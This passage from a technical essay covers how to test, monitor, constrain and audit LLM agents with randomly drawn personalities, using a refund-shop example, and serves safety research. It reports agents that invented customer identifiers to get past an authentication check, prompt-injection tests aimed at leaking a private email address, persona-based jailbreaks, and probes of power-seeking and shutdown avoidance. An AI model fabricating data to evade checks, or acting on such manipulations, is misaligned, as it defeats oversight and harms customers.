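To draw conclusions about customers in general, the evaluator has to specify how to generate test prompts at random. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. A Lumos program describes the possible situations as a graph and gives each element a probability. It then draws a random combination, turns it into a prompt, runs the model and has a judge score the result. After repeating these steps a set number of times, it calculates a confidence interval.

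A program for the refund shop could draw a firmness level, a customer's mood and a type of claim, assemble the conversation and check whether the agent wrongly denied a refund. The program would precisely define what the shop promises. A regulator could edit one line to change the share of angry customers and run the program again.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that interpret images, using 200 simulated driving scenes for each task and type of weather. In one task, the models were shown a clear road and had to say whether a right turn was possible. The 95 percent interval for Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather but 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain, a difference that an average over both would have hidden.

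They call the result in rain a critical safety failure, but the correct answer to this question was always yes. In the example they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, which many drivers would consider sensible. The interval shows precisely how often the model disagreed with the answer key, but not whether those disagreements are dangerous.

Lumos can also use BEAVER to examine each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues placed random combinations of manipulative instructions before ten requests that could make a model reveal a private email address, and tested 50 combinations for each request. For Qwen3 4B, BEAVER's lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model keeps the address private averaged 52 and 76 percent. When they instead sampled one response per prompt, the interval was 94 to 99 percent. They attribute the difference to the model's default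 settings, which make unlikely responses rarer than BEAVER's calculation assumes. An evaluator should therefore test with the settings customers will get.

The confidence intervals require every run to be independent and to follow the same probabilities. Lumos advances its random generator separately for each run, which avoids the repeated seeds described earlier. Outside tools must not change during the test or carry anything over from one run to the next. For example, an AI judge must start a new session for each conversation so that its verdict on one doesn't influence the next.

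### Estimating rates too low to observe

Many organizations can afford to run thirty thousand conversations, but they may not be able to afford three million, which is enough to test a limit of 1 in a million. Several methods are meant to estimate the rate of rare failures from far fewer runs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from a version of the model deliberately steered towards harmful responses, then weights each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The method needs access to the model's internals. With 500 samples, it can estimate the probability of harm for a single request when the true value is around 1 in 10,000.

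They first showed how much a single response can miss, as Larsen's repeated requests also did. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of the requests. Their estimates generally agreed with these large samples, but they also reported probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which a sample of 10,000 cannot confirm.

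Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases seen in testing. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model behaves badly, even if it never does so in an actual response. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the queries. Among the highest scores, the score that only 1 query in n reaches tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to more queries.

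For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used a test of 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

One of their experiments resembles drawing a personality at random. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with various jobs and personalities, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each set. Some answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method forecast the highest probability of such an answer with an average error of 5 percentage points, or 14 points where no personality in the test had reached 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that an agent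 may act differently from how it answers these questions.

The refund shop could draw 1,000 personalities, estimate each one's failure rate and use the results to forecast the highest failure rate among 100,000. The forecast is reliable only if the worst personalities in the test resemble the even worse ones that weren't drawn. If the failure rate jumped at a firmness of 7.9 instead of 7, about 60 percent of tests with 1,000 draws would include no personality above 7.9, so their forecasts could miss the jump.

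A newer method searches for failures in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study responses that are far too long. The software draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a prompt by a fixed procedure, so every prompt has a known probability. It tests 1,000 of these prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the new response is at least as long as the shortest of the 100. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, all from the worst tenth of the distribution. After three such steps, the software samples from the worst thousandth.

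If 23 percent of the prompts in the last set exceed the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.23, or about 2.3 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues obtained a figure of this size for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3,700 calls and no access to its internals. On other models, their estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but these checks did not cover much rarer events.

This approach needs a measure of how close each response came to failing. Length is one, but denying a valid refund is a yes-or-no outcome, so the shop would need a graded score, such as how strongly the agent argued against paying. The prompts are mostly strings of unrelated words. Using a different model to generate them changed one estimate by a factor of 59, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not describe ordinary use.

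### What breaks the guarantee

The most likely problem is that the test customers differ from the real ones. If angry customers make up 10 percent of the test but 50 percent of real conversations, the true failure rate could be up to five times the tested rate, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 2,000. Changes in wording can affect the failure rate far more. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for the original question and 19 percent for the worst rewording. The shop can reduce this risk by sampling its test messages from real customers' conversations, although these conversations can change after the test.

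Errors by the judge also affect the test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates a failure from the procedure for recognising it because, unlike the result of a coin toss, a language model's failures are not directly visible. If the judge misses one failure in five, the evaluator needs about 37,400 clean conversations instead of 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the judge also raises a false alarm in 1 conversation in 1,000, it will report about 37 failures in that test even for a perfect agent.

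People can review the false alarms, but they would have to read every transcript to find the failures that the judge missed. Because the evaluator controls the draw, they can sample conversations above firmness 7, where about 1 in 100 contains a failure. People can read those transcripts to find the failures, and the evaluator can then measure how many the judge catches. The result may not apply to failures at lower firmness, which could look different.

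The evaluator can also invalidate the test by stopping when the results look good. Suppose an agent's failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations, so that it should pass only 5 percent of the time. The shop plans to run 29,956 conversations, but after seeing a failure it extends the test to 47,400, hoping to see no more. If it allows itself two more such extensions, the chance of passing rises to nearly 11 percent. If it instead restarts the count after every failure, the agent is certain to pass eventually, after 190,000 conversations on average.

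Some tests allow the evaluator to look at the results after every conversation. They build on the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed sequential testing in the 1940s. The evaluator keeps a score that starts at 1. With p₀ as the limit and q as a lower rate that the evaluator hopes the agent achieves, each conversation changes the score as follows:

after a clean conversation, multiply by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀)

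after a failure, multiply by q/p₀

If the agent's true failure rate is at or above the limit, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a hoped-for rate of 1 in 100,000, an agent without failures reaches a score of 20 after about 33,300 conversations, 11 percent more than in the fixed test. Each failure divides the score by ten, and the agent needs about 25,600 conversations without failures to recover. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 will eventually pass, after about 45,000 conversations on average, whereas the fixed test would reject it a quarter of the time.

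The evaluator has to choose q before starting, and the draws still have to be independent. If the shop changes the agent's instructions after a failure, it has a new agent, whose score starts again at 1. Each new version can pass by luck, so a shop that tries twenty bad versions could expect up to one to pass on average.

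## Verifying behaviour over many steps and enforcing limits during use

The failure rates in the last section applied to whole conversations. Some agents work for hundreds of steps, and testing whole runs gets more expensive as they get longer. It would be cheaper to measure how often a single step fails and calculate the rate for a run. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

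1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 failure in 1,000 steps, a run of 50 steps has a 4.9 percent chance of containing a failure.

An agent's steps are not independent, because the model reads its earlier steps before it takes the next one. The formula that always holds uses a separate probability for each step:

P(no failure in n steps) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here pₖ is the chance that step k fails, given that every earlier step succeeded. Suppose each of the 50 steps still fails in 1 run out of 1,000. The share of runs containing a failure is 0.1 percent if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 5 percent if no run fails more than once. The independent formula gives almost the highest possible figure, so it is cautious only if the rate is right for every step. An evaluator who measures the rate on opening replies will miss any failure that takes several turns to develop.

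### A personality with three states

Suppose the refund agent has three personality states, and a program updates the state before each reply with these probabilities:

| Current state | Next: calm | Next: firm | Next: hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Firm | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hostile | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of moving to each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state. The agent starts calm, and once it becomes hostile it stays hostile for the rest of the conversation.

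After one turn the agent is firm with probability 0.05 and can't yet be hostile. It can be firm after two turns by staying calm and then turning firm, or by turning firm and staying firm, so the probability is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.08. It can be hostile after two turns only by turning firm and then hostile, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

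| Turn | Calm | Firm | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 12.0% | 4.6% |

The agent therefore reaches the hostile state within ten turns in about 4.6 percent of conversations. An evaluator who tested only the first turn would never see that state and might predict a rate of zero. An evaluator who tested only firm agents would find a 5 percent chance per turn and, treating the turns as independent, predict 40 percent over ten turns.

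The chance that an agent turns hostile depends on its starting state and the length of the conversation. An agent that starts firm has a 16.7 percent chance of turning hostile within ten turns. One that starts calm has a 26 percent chance within fifty turns, and would be certain to turn hostile eventually if the conversation never ended.

### What a model checker automates

A limit on such an agent needs a probability and usually a number of turns. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for rules of this kind. In PCTL, the rule that the chance of turning hostile within ten turns must be below 1 percent is

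P<0.01 [ F≤10 hostile ]

where F means "at some point in the future". The example agent breaks this rule. If the shop cut the chance of moving from firm to hostile from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the agent stayed firm instead, the ten-turn figure would be almost exactly 1 percent, right at the limit.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for language-model agents, gives a similar rule about actions: the probability of accessing data without prior authentication must be less than 0.01. Whether the customer has logged in is part of the conversation's history, but in a Markov chain the next state depends only on the current one. The usual solution is to include login status in the state, so that "firm, logged in" and "firm, not logged in" become two states.

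A model checker is a program that takes the chain and the rule and works out whether the rule holds. It calculates the answer backwards. Write xₛ(n) for the chance of reaching the hostile state from state s within n turns. Then

xₛ(n) = Σ P(s → s′) × xₛ′(n − 1)

with x equal to 1 in the hostile state and, when no turns remain, 0 in the others. With one turn left, the chance is 0.05 from firm and 0 from calm. With two left, it is 0.0025 from calm, and so on up to ten. For rules without a time limit, the checker solves a set of equations instead. Three states hardly need a computer, but an agent with several traits and a record of completed steps can easily have thousands.

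A model checker can also handle unpredictable customers. Suppose an angry message raises the chance of moving from calm to firm from 0.05 to 0.15. The shop can describe this as a Markov decision process, in which a choice made at each turn determines the probabilities. The checker then looks for the worst possible sequence of choices. Here the chance of hostility within ten turns rises to 11.6 percent, its maximum, when the customer is angry at every turn. The simulated patient built by Pielage and colleagues would need a larger model, because its probabilities also depend on an average carried over from earlier turns.

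Software can automatically produce the whole model for an agent that follows written rules. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) took tens of milliseconds to translate a rule-based agent's program into input for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. The translation gave every belief and plan its own variable, so the model covered everything the agent could decide. A developer could do the same for a personality state machine, which is also ordinary code, but a language model has no comparable list of beliefs and plans to translate.

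### From the state to the behaviour

The calculation for the refund agent shows how often the program selects the hostile instructions, but not what the model writes in response. The model might stay polite despite those instructions, or deny a valid refund even when told to be calm.

The shop can connect the two by measuring the failure rate in each state. In the ten replies of an average conversation, the agent writes 8.74 while calm, 1.05 while firm and 0.21 while hostile. Suppose it wrongly denies a refund in 1 reply in 100,000 when calm, 1 in 10,000 when firm and 1 in 100 when hostile. The average number of wrongful denials per conversation is then

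8.74 × 0.00001 + 1.05 × 0.0001 + 0.21 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0023

so at most 0.23 percent of conversations contain one. This limit holds even if failures cluster, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. More than 90 percent of the total comes from the hostile state, in which the agent writes only 2 percent of its replies. If the hostile rate were really 1 in 10, the total would be about nine times as high, although the state machine would pass exactly the same checks.

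The evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson method to put an upper limit on each rate, but has to measure the rates in realistic conversations. A reply written under hostile instructions at the start of a conversation may differ from one written after eight turns of argument, so a rate measured in fresh conversations may not apply to later turns, however many conversations the evaluator runs.

### Learning the chain from what the agent does

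Defining the states by what the agent has done, rather than by its instructions, can also narrow this gap. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system that watches an agent and intervenes before it breaks a safety rule. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that acts only after the rule is broken would be too late, because the danger grows the whole time the robot is away.

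To use ProbGuard, an expert first chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs. In one example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded moves, so ProbGuard gives that move a probability of 16.85 percent.

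Some possible moves may never appear in the records, and giving them a probability of zero would make the chain too optimistic. ProbGuard therefore adds a small constant to the count of every possible move. If the constant were 1 and the state had four possible moves, a move that never occurred in 184 observations would get a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5 percent. ProbGuard adds nothing to impossible moves, such as a car reaching its destination after a crash.

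While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ProbGuard prompts the agent again or stops it. In household tasks, prompting again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent compared with an unmonitored agent, while keeping 80 percent of the unmonitored agent's task completion rate. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but left more tasks unfinished than prompting again did. In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms. That is the longest warning, so it doesn't show how much notice a driver would usually get.

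Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also analyse how many recorded runs are needed for the learned chain to be close to the true one. But their analysis doesn't correct for a fact that the expert left out of the states. If the refund shop's states recorded whether the customer had logged in but not the agent's firmness, the chain would average over all the personalities, underestimating the risk from a firm agent and overestimating the risk from a lenient one. Adding the drawn firmness level to the state would fix this, but the same records would then be divided among more states.

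AgentGuard, a 2025 system by Roham Koohestani, builds a Markov decision process from the agent's behaviour while the agent is running and repeatedly checks probabilistic rules against that process, according to Dantas and colleagues. This could help when behaviour changes after a model update, but because AgentGuard learns from live use, it has little data on rare failures until they happen.

Very little other work of this kind exists. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues included in their review, 13 used temporal logic, which describes the order of events, and only one, ProbGuard, used probabilistic methods. The true number is somewhat higher, because they searched in May 2026 and a repeat search in September found ten relevant studies that the first had missed, including AgentGuard. They also say no included study applies PCTL model checking to language-model agents, but Wang, Poskitt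 and colleagues say ProbGuard computes its estimates with PCTL queries.

The survey rates the certainty of ProbGuard's warning result as very low because the result comes from one study in two domains. Most verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring offer a safeguard for one part of an agent but do not connect the agent's requirements, simulations and live records into evidence that an auditor could use.

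### Contracts between layers

Another approach splits the job of keeping an agent safe among several checks and combines their success rates. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers, each with a contract that states what the layer assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, and with what probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

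Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot that a carer sends to check on residents in Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The first layer checks the plan against the carer's wishes and the rules, such as not disturbing people who are resting. The second checks the surroundings and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls speed and force as the robot moves. They argue that no single check could do all three jobs, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The third layer matters less for an agent that only handles refunds.

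They give the layers illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 percent. Multiplying these gives 78.7 percent, but only if the layers fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance that all three succeed is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

because the failure rates can at worst add up. The exact figure comes from multiplying conditional rates, as with the steps of a run. If the second layer succeeds 94 percent of the time on plans that pass the first, and the third 96 percent of the time on those that pass both, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7 percent.

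The paper also gives a formula that adds the chances that pairs of layers fail together, and wrongly describes it as a lower bound. In the same example, the formula gives 83.0 percent, more than the 82.6 percent that the paper calculates as the exact value. The formula omits a subtraction for cases where all three layers fail at once.

Bensalem and colleagues identify two main places where independence fails. Each step in a run depends on the text before it, and layers that use the same language model can fail for the same reason. Assuming independence can overstate or understate the risk, depending on how the layers work together. If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time, always together, and both have to succeed, the assumption gives a 19 percent chance of failure when the true figure is 10. If the second layer is instead a backup for the first, as when a shop asks one copy of a model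 to check another's refunds, the assumption gives 1 percent when the true figure is still 10.

They also argue that token sampling undermines the usual statistics, because identical instructions can lead to different plans. But whole runs can differ and still be independent of each other, even though the steps inside them are not, if the model, settings and customers stay the same and every run starts fresh with its own draw. An evaluator can avoid the problem of dependent steps by counting failures by conversation, but this requires longer tests.

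### Limits on the personality

Verification estimates what an agent will do, while enforcement stops it from doing certain things. The simplest form of enforcement restricts the random draw. The shop can discard any firmness value above 7 or delete the move from firm to hostile in the state machine. Ordinary code makes the draw, so the shop can guarantee that the agent never receives those instructions, but it can't guarantee how firm the agent will sound or how often it will fail.

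A developer who steers the model's activations can limit the steering strength instead. PERSONA, a system that controls personality by adding vectors to a model's activations, sets this limit at 2. Code that clips strengths to the range from −2 to 2 would change a draw of 3.1 to 2. If the strengths were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, clipping would set about 2.3 percent of draws to each limit.

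Clipping a trait's strength at 2 ensures that it never adds more than twice the trait's vector to the activations. A limit of 2 doesn't correspond to a fixed change in behaviour, though, because the same strength has very different effects in different models. Clipping each trait separately also lets the combined change exceed any one limit. If two vectors point in nearly the same direction, applying both at strength 2 has almost the same effect as applying one at strength 4.

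Activation capping limits the activations themselves, whatever pushed them out of range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that separates a model's default assistant from the other characters it can play. The method measures how far the activations lie along that direction and corrects them only if they fall below a threshold, τ:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v) × v

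Here h is the activation, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · v is the activation's position along v. If the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, the software adds 2 units of v. If the position is 6, the software changes nothing. Ordinary steering would shift the activation along v in both cases.

In tests with prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by roughly half, with little or no loss on tests of general ability. The cap guarantees only the model's position along one direction, at the layers where the software applies it. The drop in harmful responses is a measured average, and many remained. For an agent with a random personality, a cap that keeps the model close to its default assistant might also reduce the differences that the developer sampled on purpose.

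### Rules on actions

The strongest guarantees come from rules that ignore the personality. At the end of every claim, the refund shop could run a program that looks up the purchase and the policy, and pays any refund the customer is owed but hasn't received. The program works the same way whether the agent's firmness is 2 or 8, so nobody has to test it separately at each level. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she isn't entitled to a refund and she leaves, a filter on the agent's actions would have nothing to block, but this program would still pay her.

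The guarantee holds with certainty if the records are correct, the program has no bugs and the agent cannot bypass the program. The rule must also match what the shop intends. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning tasks into a formal language. The translations were grammatically valid 96 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 25 percent of the time, so a person should check any rule that a language model writes.

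Blocking an action does not ensure that the agent then does the right thing. Dantas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which a safety system intercepted up to 94 percent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked them, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. The experiment used two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures.

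Offering the agent a permitted alternative may work better. Agent-C, another system in the survey, checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its next tool call, and steers the model towards a call that complies. On retail and airline tasks with well-defined rules, the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

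Rules about language are harder to enforce, because software has to judge whether a message is abusive or misleading, and it can get this wrong. Suppose the shop blocks a message if either of two detectors flags it, and each detector misses 2 percent of abusive messages. If their mistakes were independent, 0.04 percent of abusive messages would get through, but if both missed the same messages, 2 percent would.

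Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the worst case over every possible correlation between such detectors. Their system uses that upper limit to enforce a security policy. In tests on agents that use tools and computer terminals, it balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods. The shop could use the same approach to keep abusive messages to at most 2 percent of those the agent writes, as long as the detectors' error rates are accurate for the personality that was drawn. A detector tested mostly on calm agents might miss far more than 2 percent of the abuse from a hostile one.

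## Reconstructing one past action

A customer complains in October that the shop's agent refused her a refund in March. The agent may have broken a rule by denying a refund that the policy guaranteed. Or her claim may have been late, and the agent, which was allowed to reject it, did so because the random draw had made it unusually firm. Or the program that draws the firmness may have had a fault, such as the wrong standard deviation.

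Tests alone can't show which of these happened. With the earlier refusal rates, firmness is above 6 in 16 percent of draws but in 39 percent of refusals of late claims (0.16 × 0.6 / 0.248). If the customer's claim was late, the shop could tell her there was a 39 percent chance that her agent's firmness was above 6. It needs the record of her conversation to say more.

### What the record has to contain

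| What the shop records | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The refund policy and the customer's purchase | Whether the policy guaranteed the refund |
| The personality distribution and the version of the program that draws from it | Which firmness levels were possible, and how likely each was |
| The drawn level and the seed | Whether the program drew the level correctly |
| Everything in the model's context, including hidden instructions | Whether the model received that level, and what else could have influenced it |
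| The model's identifier, and settings such as temperature | Which system wrote the replies |
| Every tool call and its result | Whether the agent looked up the right purchase, and what it then did |
| The replies | What the agent told the customer |

The refund agent's firmness level is written in its instructions, so a complete copy of the context includes it. If a developer instead sets the level by steering activations or blending two prompts, it may not appear in the text, and the software has to log it separately.

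*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, an agent-auditing framework that records much of this list. Before each call to the model, TRACE saves the complete context and the exact request. It also logs the system instructions, every tool definition and tool call, changes to files, and how the agent selects and uses its memories of the user. TRACE was not built for random personalities, so the shop would have to add the distribution, the drawn level and its seed to the log.

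In Hagar's own experiment, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using fixed search results. Telling the models in one hidden sentence that the user liked to read a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. An investigator who had only the question and the answer would not know why the model favoured that publisher.

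Some systems store hashes instead of text. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. The safety-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) logs the model, temperature and seed for each call, but by default it stores only hashes of the prompt and response. This protects private data and can confirm that a transcript someone else kept is genuine, but it can't restore a lost transcript. A shop that expects complaints therefore has to keep the text.

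### Reading, replaying and rerunning

The record shows an investigator what the shop logged. An exact replay tests whether the same model, given the same inputs and seeds, writes the same reply. Rerunning the conversation many times with new seeds shows how typical the reply was.

If the record is true, reading it is enough to establish a rule breach. If the policy guaranteed the refund and the agent denied it in March, the agent broke the rule, whatever its firmness level. That would hold even if 300 reruns produced no wrongful denial, which would suggest that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent.

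An exact replay tests the record. If the model writes the logged reply word for word, the record very probably contains everything that determined that reply. If the reply differs, someone may have altered the record or left something out, but there are also innocent explanations.

Developers also use "replay" for something weaker. In *Pollard*, Syed and Silaghi (2026) describe software that records each step of an agent's run and can play it back. Its strict replay mode returns the stored result without calling the model or any tool, which they confirmed in 155 tests. This is convenient for stepping through a past run, but because this mode only reads the record, it can't show that the model would write the stored reply or that it wrote it in the original run.

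### Why the same inputs can give a different reply

Larsen's repeated requests showed that responses can change even at a temperature of zero, which should make an exact replay easy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to how computers round numbers and how servers group requests.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of such sums for every token.

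Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same request can produce different results mainly because server traffic varies, rather than because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. According to the lab, the calculations that models use to generate text normally give identical results if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. But servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and its size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size changes how the software splits up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. To repeat the calculation from March, the shop would have to recreate the traffic on the server at that moment.

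When two tokens, such as "approve" and "decline", are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that responses also change with the number and version of the processors. The effect was especially strong in models that reason in writing before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

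Thinking Machines Lab solves this by doing the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different responses before the change and one after it. The change also increased the time for a speed test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

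Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, set stricter conditions for exact replay. Their system works out which part of a group of agents caused an accident, partly by replaying events. An exact replay requires an unchanged model, deterministic software, fixed seeds, and a server that runs one replay at a time and nothing else. They warn that processing requests together can make a replay inexact, even with software designed to keep batch size from affecting the output. The single response in Thinking Machines Lab's test seems to contradict this, though the two groups may have used different software. A shop that wants exact replays should therefore test its own system before the complaint, because it can't change afterward how the server ran in March.

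Most shops rent their model from a provider and control none of this. The provider may have changed its hardware or replaced the model under the same name since March, so a rerun is a new experiment on a possibly different system. Because the model can change, TRACE logs both the model name it requested and the one the provider reports. Du and Chen acknowledge that replays on hosted models offer only statistical support. They repeat the replay several times and report a confidence interval and a measure of how closely the new actions match the recorded ones.

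### How typical the refusal was

Suppose that, according to the record, the customer's claim was four days late and her agent's firmness was 7.1. The shop reruns the agent's final decision 200 times at that level, and the agent refuses 120 times, or 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 53 to 67 percent. The refusal was therefore normal for the personality her agent was given. At a firmness of 5, the agent refuses 40 times out of 200, or 20 percent.

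These rates also give a minimum probability that she was refused because of the draw. Out of 100 customers like her, about 60 would be refused at a firmness of 7.1 and 20 at 5. Even if all 20 were among the 60, the other 40 would have got their money at the lower level. So the chance that an agent with a firmness of 5 would have paid her is at least two-thirds, if the estimated rates are right and held in March. Du and Chen use similar reasoning. Their system changes the suspected cause, reruns the events and reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a set amount.

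Rerunning only the final decision can make the draw look less important than it was, because an agent at 5 may stay stubborn to be consistent with the firm replies already in the context. Rerunning the whole conversation avoids this, but the customer's messages stop making sense once the agent's replies differ from the originals, so someone has to simulate her side.

An investigator who compares many levels can also mistake chance for an effect. Suppose the shop reruns the conversation once at each of seven levels and scores how harsh each reply is. Even if firmness has no effect, the gap between the harshest and mildest replies will be about 2.4 times the typical gap between two reruns at one level, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report making this error in an early draft of their study of discrimination by agents. They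 compared the spread across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs, which inflates the result by a factor of 2.25, and mistook the inflated result for a substantial disparity. Tetteh and colleagues likewise saw one of their measures jump, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

### Redrawing until the result suits the shop

The record may show a firmness of 7.1, but the shop could have chosen that number. A dishonest shop could keep drawing until it got a level above 7, which would take about 47 attempts on average and almost no time. If it did this for only ten expensive claims out of a thousand, the logged draws would probably still pass the chi-square test described earlier.

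*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) analysed this problem before companies used language models to make such decisions. Any result that a random process could have produced looks valid, however unlikely. If a coin is weighted to land heads 99 times out of 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper. An official could pick the result directly, rerun the program until it gives the desired answer, or draw many results in advance and choose which person gets which. Publishing the program's code doesn't prove that a particular run produced the result.

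They set four requirements for a fair procedure. The operator must apply the same policy to everyone, and must fix and record it before knowing whom it will affect. Each decision must be reproducible from the policy and its inputs, and nobody with an interest in the outcome may control the random choices. A hosted model's replies aren't reliably reproducible, but the draw that sets the firmness can meet all four requirements because ordinary code performs it.

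One of the tools they recommend is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a secret without revealing it. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) explains how airport security could use one to choose passengers for searches. Each morning the agency commits to a secret number and then rolls dice in public, and the sum of the two determines who gets searched. At the end of the day it reveals the secret so that passengers can check the choices. The refund shop could do the same:

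1. Before opening, the shop picks a long random number, R, and keeps it secret. It computes a hash of R together with the personality distribution and the program version, and publishes the hash where it can't later change it.
2. A public source that the shop doesn't control then produces another random number, S.
3. When the customer files her claim, the program computes a hash of R, S and her order number, and converts it to a decimal between 0 and 1. Hers is 0.9834. Since 98.34 percent of the declared distribution lies below 7.1, her agent gets a firmness of 7.1.
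4. At the end of the day, the shop reveals R. The customer or an auditor computes the hash from step 1 again and checks that it matches the published one. They then repeat step 3 and check that the result is 7.1.

R has to be long because people can guess a short secret. If the shop published a hash of the firmness level alone, to two decimal places, anyone could hash all 601 levels from 2.00 to 8.00 and see which one matched.

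The public number S prevents a subtler form of cheating, which cryptographers call grinding. Suppose the shop knows in the morning that three troublesome customers will file claims that day. Without S, it could try different values of R until all three got a firmness above 7, which would take about 100,000 attempts, before publishing the hash. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) measures a grinding attack on a related system and tests a public source of random numbers, called a beacon, as the defence.

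The shop could still cheat by holding a claim overnight to get a new draw, or by refusing to reveal R. The rules should base the draw on the day the customer files her claim, and treat a missing R as a violation. Using the order number also stops her from getting a new draw that day by restarting the chat.

If the calculation gives 5.3 but the instructions contain 7.1, the investigator has found a fault in the program or a false record. If it gives 7.1, the number was drawn properly, and the customer got an unfavorable value by chance. The investigator can't tell from the commitment what the model did with that number.

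### Checking that the provider sampled as claimed

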